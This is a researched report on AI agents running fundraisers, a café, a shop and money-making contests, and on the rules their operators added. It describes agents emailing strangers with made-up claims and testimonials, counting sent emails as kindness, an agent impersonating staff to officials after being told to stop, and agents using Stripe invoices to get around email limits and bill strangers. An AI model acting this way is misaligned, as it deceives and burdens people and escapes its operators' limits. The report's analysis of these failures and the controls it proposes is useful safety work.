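In their first fundraiser, the agents raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving, so the donations never passed through the agents.

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that viewers who followed the agents' progress were the main source of donations. Viewers also wasted the agents' time by asking for a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, a game of Wordle and maths tutoring in Spanish. Staff had to urge the agents to stop writing progress trackers.

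The agents could hardly contact anyone by email. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a summary written by a model, describes several agents typing the subject line into the "To" field and the message into the subject field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further with its thank-you email to donors, but it had invented the address, and a person had to tell it that the address wasn't real and that debugging wouldn't help.

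Websites did more than AI Digest to limit the agents' outreach. Tekofsky reports that Reddit suspended the agent using OpenAI's o1 for being a bot while it was still earning the upvotes it needed to post about the fundraiser. The Claude agents refused to tick boxes saying "I am not a robot". By the last day, both of the team's Twitter accounts were suspended or inaccessible.

### Three hundred emails

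AI Digest had an early warning in September 2025, when the agents designed an experiment and recruited people for it. Staff intervened because the agents were about to unintentionally mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval.

On 20 October, AI Digest gave the agents the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 made a website that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. From 3 November, the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks, most of which contained false statements.

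The false claims about the benefits website began after a charity turned it down. Heifer International, an anti-poverty group, was the only charity to answer the agents, and two of its representatives separately declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the website, and told the other agents that Heifer had declined it but also "validated" it. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer had found the website valuable, then that it had tested it, and then that it had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 had understood the refusal it received and recorded it in its memory, but still told other charities that Heifer was "deploying globally".

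There was no such misunderstanding about the puzzle game, but the agents' emails about it also became false, usually after the first five or ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also sent only seven, which included some made-up endorsements, and Tekofsky suspects it would have got worse if it had sent dozens.

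AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for evidence that they meant to deceive people. It found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so, according to AI Village. But Tekofsky found no such intention behind the emails to charities, so a monitor that searched only for plans to lie would have missed those emails. Comparing each claim about Heifer with Heifer's replies, which were in the agents' inboxes, would have worked better.

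Only a few dozen of the emails reached anybody, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. No safeguard caused these failures. If 40 emails arrived, about 87% failed, and agents that could find real addresses would have sent the same false claims to more than seven times as many people.

Tekofsky's account appeared on 21 November, so AI Digest knew about the problem by then. It waited another five weeks before telling the agents not to send unsolicited email.

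### "Random acts of kindness"

On 22 December 2025, AI Digest asked its ten active agents to perform "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The goal therefore practically required the agents to contact people, and AI Digest set no limit on whom they could contact.

The agents counted sent emails instead of grateful replies. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), another summary by a model, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. Their checks were rigorous but established only that Gmail had sent the message. By Christmas Day one count had reached 157 acts, but the agents had a single confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. GPT-5.2 wrote "no reply needed" in its note to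 The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing, which made the act less likely to count.

This time the email addresses were real. Claude Opus 4.5 had discovered that adding ".patch" to the URL of a change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. On Christmas Day it used this method to find the address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8.

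*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from the public transcript. Claude found Pike's address at 18:37 UTC and typed it into Gmail, but its session ended before it could write anything else. It added a subject in the next session and six paragraphs of thanks in the one after. It reported sending the email at 18:43. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, that morning.

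Three times in those six minutes, Claude announced that it was writing to Pike and had not yet sent the email. Anyone watching could have stopped it, but AI Digest had no procedure requiring someone to watch.

Pike responded furiously on Bluesky. He objected to the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet and society, and found it insulting that one of its machines had thanked him for making software simpler. Van Rossum replied only "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness and asked them to discuss this with the whole Village.

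Every email carried a notice that it came from an AI system and that conversations with the system were public by default. Anyone who replied, even to a thank-you note, would therefore have their reply published.

### Should a person have read the emails?

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought AI Digest's earlier post on false emails had missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them write to strangers without human review. He also thought only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. A smaller complaint was about the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it wasn't running.

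Adam Binksmith, the Village's co-creator, replied that the project studies how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, and that agents need real accounts to do this. He said the agents had emailed few people until recently. He accepted that AI Digest should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty, but he thought the emails had wasted very little time. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him defending the value of observing how agents pursue open-ended goals.

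Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours in total. But these people got nothing from the research and had not agreed to take part in it. The time spent per email is also a poor measure of the burden if many operators do the same, since a well-known programmer could then receive hundreds of emails a week.

Willison is right that AI Digest should have reviewed the emails, but a review might not have stopped the one to Pike. Binksmith admitted that people had reacted more negatively than his team would have predicted, so a reviewer from that team might have approved a polite, accurate message written for a goal the team had chosen. A reviewer who had seen the two rejections could more easily have stopped the false claims about Heifer.

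### Why removing Gmail would not have been enough

Willison at first thought that telling agents not to send email was a poor solution when AI Digest could disable their accounts. He changed his mind because an agent with a browser and an unrestricted computer could register for free webmail elsewhere. An operator that disables accounts therefore also has to tell its agents not to send email.

Opening another account isn't always easy for an agent, because websites use CAPTCHAs, which are tests to tell people from software. AI Digest lists these among the obstacles that kept the agents from recruiting enough people for their September experiment. Without a Google account, the agents would also have lost an easy way to sign in to other sites. Removing Gmail would therefore have reduced unsolicited outreach considerably, but the agents could still have used GitHub, forums and the contact forms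 on people's websites. Removing it would also have stopped them from answering people who wrote to them.

As a compromise, the mail server could hold any email to a new address until a staff member releases it. This would enforce approval for Gmail, so the instruction would only need to cover other routes. An agent could still evade the requirement by opening a new webmail account, but not by forgetting a rule or misjudging whether a message was welcome. AI Digest chose to rely on instructions and had to keep extending them.

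| Date | What AI Digest told the agents |
|---|---|
| April to December 2025 | No general rule on unsolicited outreach |
| 26 December 2025 | Send no unsolicited email to anyone who hasn't contacted you first |
| 37 minutes later | Make no code contributions or comments on GitHub either |
| Early April 2026 | Don't post on websites that haven't expressed an interest in your posts |
| Mid-April 2026 | Ask for approval before any unsolicited outreach to people |

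The second instruction followed so quickly because the agents had responded to the first by preparing contributions to other people's software. They still had a goal that required kindness to strangers, and nobody had mentioned GitHub. As far as anyone can tell, they weren't looking for a loophole. A maintainer who has to read ten unwanted code changes from an agent may well lose more time than Pike did.

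The agents stopped again after the second instruction. They wrote a guide to kindness based on consent and built a web form where people could ask them for help. They asked Binksmith to approve the form and spent the afternoon checking Gmail for an answer, which didn't come that day. The instruction worked in this case, since the agents had a motive to launch the form and waited anyway.

### The 2026 campaign

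In April 2026 the agents celebrated the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF), a medical charity. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, set a goal of $5,000 and sent every donation straight to the charity. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro, assured donors, "We agents never touch the money". This arrangement protected the donations but couldn't keep the campaign from reaching people who didn't want to hear about it.

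The outreach rule was at first a ban. In an earlier post in *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, the same agent, gemini-3-1-pro, quotes Binksmith forbidding unsolicited outreach to humans, including posts on "websites that haven't expressed their interest in you posting there". The agent cancelled a plan to promote the campaign on IndieHackers, a forum for people who start small online businesses. It also listed Hacker News and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as off-limits.

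AI Digest then replaced the ban with an approval tool. Staff see each message and its recipient, and they approve it only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith says AI Digest added the tool because the agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who have contacted them or to write to AI systems outside the Village.

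The test of substantial value is much stricter than requiring a message to be polite and true. The email to Pike would probably fail it. Most fundraising appeals would probably fail too, because they mainly benefit the charity, unless staff count the chance to give as a benefit to the donor.

The tool arrived on day 378 of the Village, and a bug lost every request the agents made that day, according to AI Digest. Tekofsky fixed it on day 379 and encouraged the agents to do more than post links. Approvals were still slow, and the agent's $320 update describes several requests that were waiting. AI Digest's accounts don't give the number of requests, the number the staff approved or the approval times.

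The wait could easily get longer as the Village grows. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents working eight hours a day. If each agent made one request an hour and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take more than seven hours a day.

People still helped with the campaign although they could no longer write in the group chat. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also pointed out that the campaign's thank-you letter generator was misleading, because the letters didn't come from the agents and weren't personal. The agents fixed the problems Minuteandone reported.

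### Did the rule cost the charity money?

The 2026 campaign raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the 2025 total, even though the agents were far more capable. The outreach rule is an obvious possible cause, but much else had changed since 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Could viewers write in the group chat? | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited outreach | No general rule | Banned, then allowed with approval |
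| Twitter (now X) followers | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About ten, for GPT-5.4 |
| Main audience for the promotion | People | Other AI agents |
| Total the agents thought they had to beat | None | $232 until day 378, then $1,984 |

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were excited to follow the agents, because the closed chat gave viewers less to do and an AI fundraiser was no longer such a novelty. She doesn't mention the outreach rule. That rule can't explain the small following on X, because the agents could post there in both years.

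The rule may have indirectly led the agents to promote the campaign to other AIs, which are unlikely to donate. In its $205 post, the agent wrote that the ban had left only platforms that welcomed agents. Tekofsky instead traces the habit to the week before, which the agents had spent talking to agents outside the Village. Both explanations could be true.

The agents also had the wrong target for weeks. They mistook $232, a figure on an old page, for the previous year's total and believed they had already beaten it. After Binksmith corrected them, gemini-3-1-pro appealed in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* for help reaching the real figure.

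The average gift in 2026 was $30, so the campaign would have needed about 49 more donors to match the 2025 total. If one stranger in a hundred gave $30 after an unsolicited email, a rate assumed here only for illustration, the agents would have had to email about 4,900 people. There is little sign that cold messages raised much in 2025, when the agents could barely send an email and most of the money came from people who were already watching.

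The rule therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall. It may still have cost the charity more than a comparison with 2025 suggests, because the 2026 agents could find real addresses and would have been better at outreach. AI Digest could have measured this by giving each approved message its own donation link and counting the donations through each.

### How websites received the agents, and whether they broke the rule

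Some sites and readers objected to the agents' posts. Hashnode, a blogging site for programmers, deleted a post by the Gemini agent for not meeting its guidelines. On the EA Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced the campaign in an open thread, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) followed with two updates, both of which readers downvoted. One commenter asked the agents to read the forum's norms, saying that the comments were promotional and that nobody had explained how the charity related to effective altruism.

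It isn't clear whether these comments broke the rule. The December instructions had covered email and GitHub, and a comment in an open thread is not quite a message to a stranger. The updates date from days 367 and 371, slightly before the Gemini agent's post about the broader ban on uninvited posting, and the forum's reaction may have prompted that ban. But if Binksmith had already announced the ban by day 371, the second update violated it.

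It is also doubtful that the rule allowed posting on Dev.to, another blogging site for programmers. The rule required the site to have expressed an interest. The agent continued to post there because it had found the site "a welcoming space", but it was not an impartial judge of whether the site was interested. Tekofsky also says that Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality. She doesn't say whether it had approval or whether the ban was already in force.

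Agents were still allowed to contact other AIs, so much of the spam shifted to them. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. These comments didn't reach strangers' inboxes, but the platform's operator had to store them.

The exemption may also have let the campaign reach people indirectly, because an approval tool that covers only messages to humans can't stop another operator's agent from passing a message on. ColonistOne, an AI agent that does marketing for a network called The Colony, introduced itself on the EA Forum and said "a fellow agent" had mentioned the forum in connection with a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The Village's agents were promoting their campaign on The Colony at the time, so the fellow agent may well have been one of them.

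The same problem arose in later business contests where agents had money to spend. Andon Labs banned cold outreach, and Bottleneck Labs' agents sent spam. The Village's rule was tested less severely in one respect, because its agents stood to gain nothing for themselves and no customer was urging them to break it. AI Digest has since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could compare the emails with the requests that staff approved and count how often an agent emailed someone without using the approval tool.

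## What changed when agents ran premises and managed staff?

An agent that manages a shop or café has to write to strangers to get suppliers, permits and staff. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm, run by another called Mona. Andon Labs signed the leases and employed the workers. That protected the workers, but it committed the company for much longer than any snack order did. Mona is best known for mistakenly ordering thousands of gloves and napkins, but those were probably among its least expensive mistakes.

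### Who signed, who employed and who could spend

Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease and then explained the task to Luna. Luna later claimed to have signed the lease, according to PYMNTS, although the law required a human notary. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says the company also signed the café's lease and handed it to Mona.

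| | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the lease? | Andon Labs, for three years | Andon Labs |
| Who employs the staff? | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| What could the agent buy without asking? | Most stock, with a company card | Stock and supplies, with no known limit per order |
| What did Andon Labs keep for itself? | Approval of significant purchases, and the final step in a dismissal | Some technical work, and the right to step in |

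It is unclear how large a purchase must be to count as "significant". SFist (2026) mentions no conditions for Luna beyond its budget and the goal of making a profit. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it decides most orders and schedules without human input and takes harder matters to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs. If Luna judges which matters are hard enough, the approval gate is only an instruction, because the card works whether or not Luna asks. A limit set by the card's issuer would make approval necessary for purchases above it.

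Andon Labs said it would intervene at the café if an outcome was unacceptable, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). Correcting mistakes this way depends on somebody noticing them. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby and looks after the register and the technology but rarely comes in.

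Some hard limits came from the law rather than from Andon Labs. Luna couldn't legally have signed the lease even if the company had allowed it. In Sweden, many official services require BankID, a digital identity that belongs to a person, but Mona could apply for outdoor seating because the police's online service didn't require BankID.

### Gloves, napkins and tomatoes

By mid-May the café had made about $5,700 in sales. If that money went into the same account as the budget, Mona had spent about $22,000, which is the missing $16,000 plus the sales revenue. Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, nine litres of coconut milk, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

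Needless supplies can't have cost nearly as much as Landymore suggests in blaming them for the loss of more than three quarters of the budget. At fairly generous guesses of 10 cents for a glove, 2 cents for a napkin, $4 for a kilogram of tomatoes, 40 cents for an egg, $40 for a first-aid kit and $5 for a litre of coconut milk, the whole list comes to about $760, less than 5% of the $16,000. Not all of it was waste, either. Qahwa World estimates 50 to 80 customers a day, and 65 customers a day taking one napkin each would finish 6,000 in about three months.

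Most of the money probably went on opening the café. AJC (2026) reports that much of it paid for one-time set-up costs, and that it was hoped the business would stabilise afterwards. Andon Labs has not given itemised accounts, so it is unclear how much went on set-up and how much on bread that went stale, or whether the balance had to cover rent and wages.

The later figures are worse. When Nextgov/FCW's columnist visited in June, a screen in the café showed that 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had fallen to 18,486 since 15 March, a loss of 93.8%. The café had lost another 715 kronor before lunch that day. It isn't clear why the starting sum is larger than the $21,000 reported in May. Andon Labs may have added money, or the two figures may count different things.

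At 715 kronor a day, the remaining money would have lasted 26 days. But the café was still open and still unprofitable when Tuutti wrote about it in November, so Andon Labs has presumably added more money. This is reasonable for an experiment the operator wants to continue, but it means the starting balance did not limit what the café could lose.

### Would a better memory have helped?

Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, blames Mona's limited context window. She told the Associated Press that when an old order drops out of it, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This would explain why Mona bought too much bread on some days, and perhaps how the gloves piled up, but not why it bought the tomatoes. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona bought them for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast. Mona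 remembered the problem and chose a bad solution. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

A simple stock check would have caught both kinds of mistake. Before an order goes out, software works out how long the goods would last:

days of supply = (stock + orders on the way + new order) ÷ daily use

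The software holds any order that would last more than, say, 30 days. If the baristas used 40 gloves a day, an order of 3,000 would last 75 days, so the software would hold it. Canned tomatoes appear in no recipe, so their daily use is zero and the software would hold any order for them. The software needs no language model, and it keeps a record of orders after they leave the agent's context window.

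A café sometimes needs a new ingredient, and a barista could release those orders. The baristas knew what went into the sandwiches and that the kitchen had no stove, so they would have been better reviewers than anyone in San Francisco. Instead, they saw Mona's purchases only after delivery, and displayed the strangest ones to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

By June Mona was running on OpenAI's GPT 5.5 instead of Gemini, and the barista Kajetan Grzelczak had noticed that it now checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. Yet on the day Nextgov/FCW visited, Mona hadn't ordered any buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key. The stock check would need a minimum as well as a maximum to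 catch the missing buns, and software could check delivery times against the staff's shifts.

### Emails to officials and suppliers

The mistakes also wasted outsiders' time. Mona's first application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this much worse than the AI Village's thank-you emails, and again calls for human review.

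His argument is strongest for the police, because an official has to process the application however bad the sketch is. A supplier earns money from the café and can charge for changes or refuse further orders.

PYMNTS reports that Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it then wrote under another colleague's name. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or taken it to cover only the first colleague. A licence obtained through a false identity could cause trouble for the business later.

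Mail software could add a fixed signature saying that the sender is an AI, but Mona could still claim to be somebody else in the body of the email. It would be safer for the software to hold every email addressed to a public authority until a person has read it. This would take little time, because a café sends few such emails.

### The dismissal in August

Luna's clearest mistake with its staff was failing to act on one worker's repeated lateness. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the employee handbook Luna wrote provided for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and possible dismissal if the lateness continued. The worker, who later lost the job, was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift.

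TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising The Decoder's report, says Luna wrote the handbook six days before hiring the worker and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The shop opened 68 minutes late on one shift when nobody else was working. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but Stan reports that for months it took no step affecting the worker's contract.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes complaints besides lateness. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then forbade it, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" before leaving the shop unattended.

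People at Andon Labs started the process that led to the dismissal by asking Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Ynetnews reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and only later recommended dismissal. People then reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs admits that it had to remind Luna to act, but calls this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. It would be more accurate to say that Luna recommended a dismissal after its operator had suggested one.

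Barmann also thought the humans had led Luna to the decision. Asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" hints at the answer. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and says the most advanced ones made the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays used the same question, the results reflect both the models' response to that hint and their judgment of lateness. Andon Labs could separate the two by asking the same question about a punctual worker, or by giving the models the handbook and the shift records and asking only what to do next.

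The dismissal is weak evidence about whether human review would protect a worker from an unfair boss, because the reviewers had raised the question themselves and could easily accept Luna's answer. A real test would need an agent that tried to dismiss someone without good reason.

The case against the worker also had a weak point, because someone whose manager lets 11 late arrivals pass without a record may reasonably think lateness doesn't matter. It would be fairer for a manager who has been ignoring the rule to announce that enforcement is starting again and count only late arrivals after that. Luna's first recommendation, a formal warning, was closer to this than its second.

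Andon Labs thought Luna was also too quick to recommend a replacement, who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified.

### Commitments that outlast the budget

During Happy Hour, Andon Labs' shop agent could cancel half a million dollars of promises with a few messages, but a lease can't be cancelled so easily. If Andon Market's rent is $6,000 a month and its two full-time workers each earn $20 an hour, rent and wages would come to about $12,900 a month. They would use up a $100,000 budget in less than eight months, even if Luna bought no stock. Rent for the full three-year lease would be $216,000. In the exposure formula, that whole sum is an obligation from the day Andon Labs signs, whatever the balance in Luna's account.

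A lease should therefore require approval before it is signed. Reviewing the monthly payments would achieve little, because the tenant already owes the rent by then. Andon Labs had this safeguard because it signed both leases itself. It also needs a reserve outside the agent's budget to pay the landlord and the staff if the agent spends everything.

Job offers also need to be checked before they go out. When Claudius offered an Anthropic employee a security job, nobody was depending on the wages. But an applicant who accepts a job from Luna may give up another one, and might not get it back if the offer were cancelled the next day. Fortune reports that the café's agent screened applicants, interviewed them and made offers by itself. Andon Labs has promised to step in if a salary is poor, but that helps only if the company sees the figure before the applicant does.

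Guaranteed pay protects workers if an agent runs out of money, but it doesn't protect them from unfair treatment. Luna was paying female employees less, according to the headline of an earlier SFist story linked in Barmann's article. One person's higher wage could explain the difference in such a small shop, but an employer would still want to check. Applicants also need to know whether an AI is interviewing them. The first line of Mona's job advertisement said that an AI was hiring. Luna admitted to being an AI when asked but didn't always volunteer it, according to Particle's *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*.

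A worker who loses a job needs a person to appeal to. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes an Amazon Flex driver whom an automated system dismissed in 2021 after years of good performance. The driver complained and got generic automated replies. At Andon Market people did review the decision, but an appeal should go to somebody who had no part in making it, and in a company with about ten employees that person may have to be an outsider.

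Customers also face risks. Qahwa World reports that experts have asked who would be liable if the café gave somebody food poisoning. Mona can't be held liable, and the obvious candidate is Andon Labs, though the baristas handle the food. According to Fortune, the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. That is reassuring about the working conditions, but it is little evidence of whether an agent that can't see or smell the food will order and store it safely.

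Even switching the agent off becomes harder. Stopping Claudius would have left an office fridge unattended, but stopping Luna would leave two employees without a manager and the local artists who supply goods on consignment with nobody to ask for payment. The operator needs a person who knows the business well enough to take over the same day.

### Research or marketing?

Backlund told Good Morning America that Andon Labs wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. Petersson gave a broader reason in Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, which was to start a discussion about whether society wants AI bosses. The company is especially interested in dismissals. Petersson worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. If he is right, a record of how a lenient agent like Luna behaved is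 useful.

Barmann sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to promote the start-up behind it, though he concedes that it may also be a preview of real businesses. The shop had made no profit by August, and Slashdot headlined its September summary of a reporter's visit "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". These results are as consistent with an advertisement as with an experiment, and the founders had said from the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

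The charge that these experiments are publicity is partly right, though they can also be research. Andon Labs now offers outsiders the platform that runs its businesses, so it gains from every story about them, including the embarrassing ones. But it also published failures that a pure advertisement would probably have left out, such as Mona impersonating its staff to a licensing office.

If Andon Labs published a list of every purchase the staff blocked, every reminder they gave and every sum they added to the budget, other operators would learn more from it than from anecdotes about eggs and gloves. The list would also help to test the company's claim, on its Y Combinator profile, that the safety humans provide is "a mirage". In its two most ambitious businesses, the company kept humans involved in signing the lease and dismissing a worker.

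## What happened when agents could pay without a person's approval?

In two contests held in the second half of 2026, agents could spend money from their own bank accounts without a person's approval. In both, they lost less than a fifth of the money. But in Bottleneck Labs' contest, agents sent thousands of emails and billed strangers $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. Andon Labs' contest banned cold outreach and seems to have had none, though the ban may not be the reason.

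### One agent and an iPhone app

Bottleneck Labs started with a single agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. For 24 hours, it ran GutCheck, an existing iPhone app with 61 users (*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*). The agent had an unlocked Mac mini, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs prompted it to grow the business as much as possible.

The agent made some useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from setting up advertisements with Apple or Meta. It asked the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome whether it could promote the app on the group's forum. He said yes, and when an anti-bot check blocked the agent, he agreed to post for it.

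As the deadline approached, the agent behaved worse. It sent bulk emails to people who had signed up to test the app. To raise the number of users, it also set up a $99.50 campaign on TestFi, which supplies paid testers. The campaign rewarded the testers for buying the app, so the agent was in effect paying people to become customers.

The agent then had trouble paying TestFi. It created a virtual card but couldn't retrieve the security code because the bank's software was broken. Its login for the other card expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, whose wallet was empty. It tried a bank transfer through Stripe without the necessary password, and finally wrote to TestFi for transfer instructions. The final balance was $250.50, which is $99.50 less than the starting $350, so the payment apparently went through.

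These obstacles were accidental, and the agent responded to each one by looking for another way to pay. Requiring a person's approval might not have stopped the purchase either. A reviewer who saw only "$99.50 for user testing" would probably have approved it, because the problem was in the campaign's settings.

GutCheck gained five users and no revenue. Bottleneck Labs concluded that giving the agent an email address "might have been a mistake", but gave one to each of the seven agents in its next trial.

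### Seven agents with $300 each

The seven agents had to think of a business that would make as much money as possible. This time they had browsing tools designed to get past CAPTCHAs, which had been one of the first agent's main obstacles.

In 72 hours, the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Their combined balance fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Bottleneck Labs counted 76 views of the agents' paid advertisements and 11 genuine visitors to their websites.

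Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and the one running on Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages, got no replies, and started buying exposure instead. Most of the harm that Bottleneck Labs highlights came from the two agents running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and xAI's Grok 4.5.

### How an email limit led to invoices

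Qwen built a service called CodeProbe that checked public software projects on GitHub for problems. Qwen emailed free reports on several projects to their owners to try to sell them a more detailed audit. At least one person liked the report and praised CodeProbe on X in exchange for a free audit.

Then Qwen reached the sending limit of Inkbox, its email provider. It bought a subscription to another provider, Mailjet, and sent 113 more emails before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account. Qwen next thought of using Stripe invoices. When a business creates an invoice with a customer's email address and an amount, Stripe emails the customer a request to pay. Qwen noted in its reasoning that these emails were likely to arrive and were "not subject to my email limits".

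Qwen sent 50 invoices to strangers, for between $49 and $599 each. They totaled $12,350, which was 41 times the money in its account at the start. In its reasoning, Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free audit. They hadn't asked for the audit either.

Grok found the same workaround on a separate computer. After using up its allowance at Resend, another email service, it sent $81 of invoices and noted that this "bypasses our email!" Two models from different companies did much the same thing, so the problem was probably not specific to Qwen.

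Each provider's limit stopped an agent from sending too much through that provider, as the provider presumably intended. But none of the limits restricted how many strangers an agent could contact in total. Having money also let Qwen contact more people, because it could pay for a second provider out of its $300.

An invoice is worse than an ordinary sales email because somebody may pay it by mistake. A bookkeeper at a small company could easily assume that a colleague had ordered a $49 software audit. If five of the 50 recipients had paid the average of $247, Qwen would have received $1,235, about four times its starting balance. That would have made it the most successful agent in the trial by the standard in its prompt.

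Bottleneck Labs halted Qwen's run when it saw recipients' emails about the spam, then voided all the invoices. It did the same with Grok. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices before anyone had paid, but it could not take back the emails the agents had sent.

Monitoring should have caught the invoices sooner. Bottleneck Labs' software recorded every message, tool call and piece of reasoning, including Qwen's plan to use Stripe. Staff halted the run only after strangers complained, so either nobody was reading the record closely enough or nobody acted on it. An automatic alert for invoices to people who had never replied to the agent would have been easy to write and should have gone off at the first invoice.

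A hard limit would have been better still. In Project Vend, Claudius sent a payment link to a customer who had already asked for something. Bottleneck Labs could similarly have let the agents take payments on their websites but held every invoice until the customer had placed an order. An agent with an unlocked computer might have tried to open an account with another payment company, but such companies usually verify who owns a business, and passing that check is harder than signing up for email.

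### Emails to job seekers

Grok decided that rewriting résumés was the quickest way to make money, because people would pay for it immediately. It called the service ApplyBoost and collected email addresses from Hacker News, where programmers looking for work post their contact details in "Who wants to be hired?" threads. It then offered these people a free keyword check and a paid rewrite.

The job seekers had published their email addresses so that employers could write to them. ApplyBoost used the addresses for a different purpose, and its messages reached people who had good reason to open every email. Some replied "STOP" or "stop spamming me". One started a public thread asking whether anyone else was getting these emails, and reported receiving about three a day.

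It isn't clear how many people Grok contacted. Bottleneck Labs says in its summary that Grok collected about 780 addresses from several threads, and later that it found 373 in one thread and emailed them. Both could be true if Grok didn't email every address it collected. In any case, most recipients can't have received three emails a day for the whole trial, because nine emails to each of 373 people would make 3,357, more than all seven agents sent.

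### The cost of the models

The seven agents spent about $360 from their accounts, while the models they ran on cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800, or nearly eight dollars for each dollar the agents spent. Model fees averaged $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had been given to invest.

Running an agent can be expensive, partly because its software sends the model a large amount of text at every step, including much of what the agent has already read. In the 24-hour trial, the agent made 1,129 tool calls and used 320.7 million input tokens, or about 284,000 per call. The reported loss in that trial was $447, but the accounts had fallen by only $99.50. The other $347.50 was presumably the charge for using the model.

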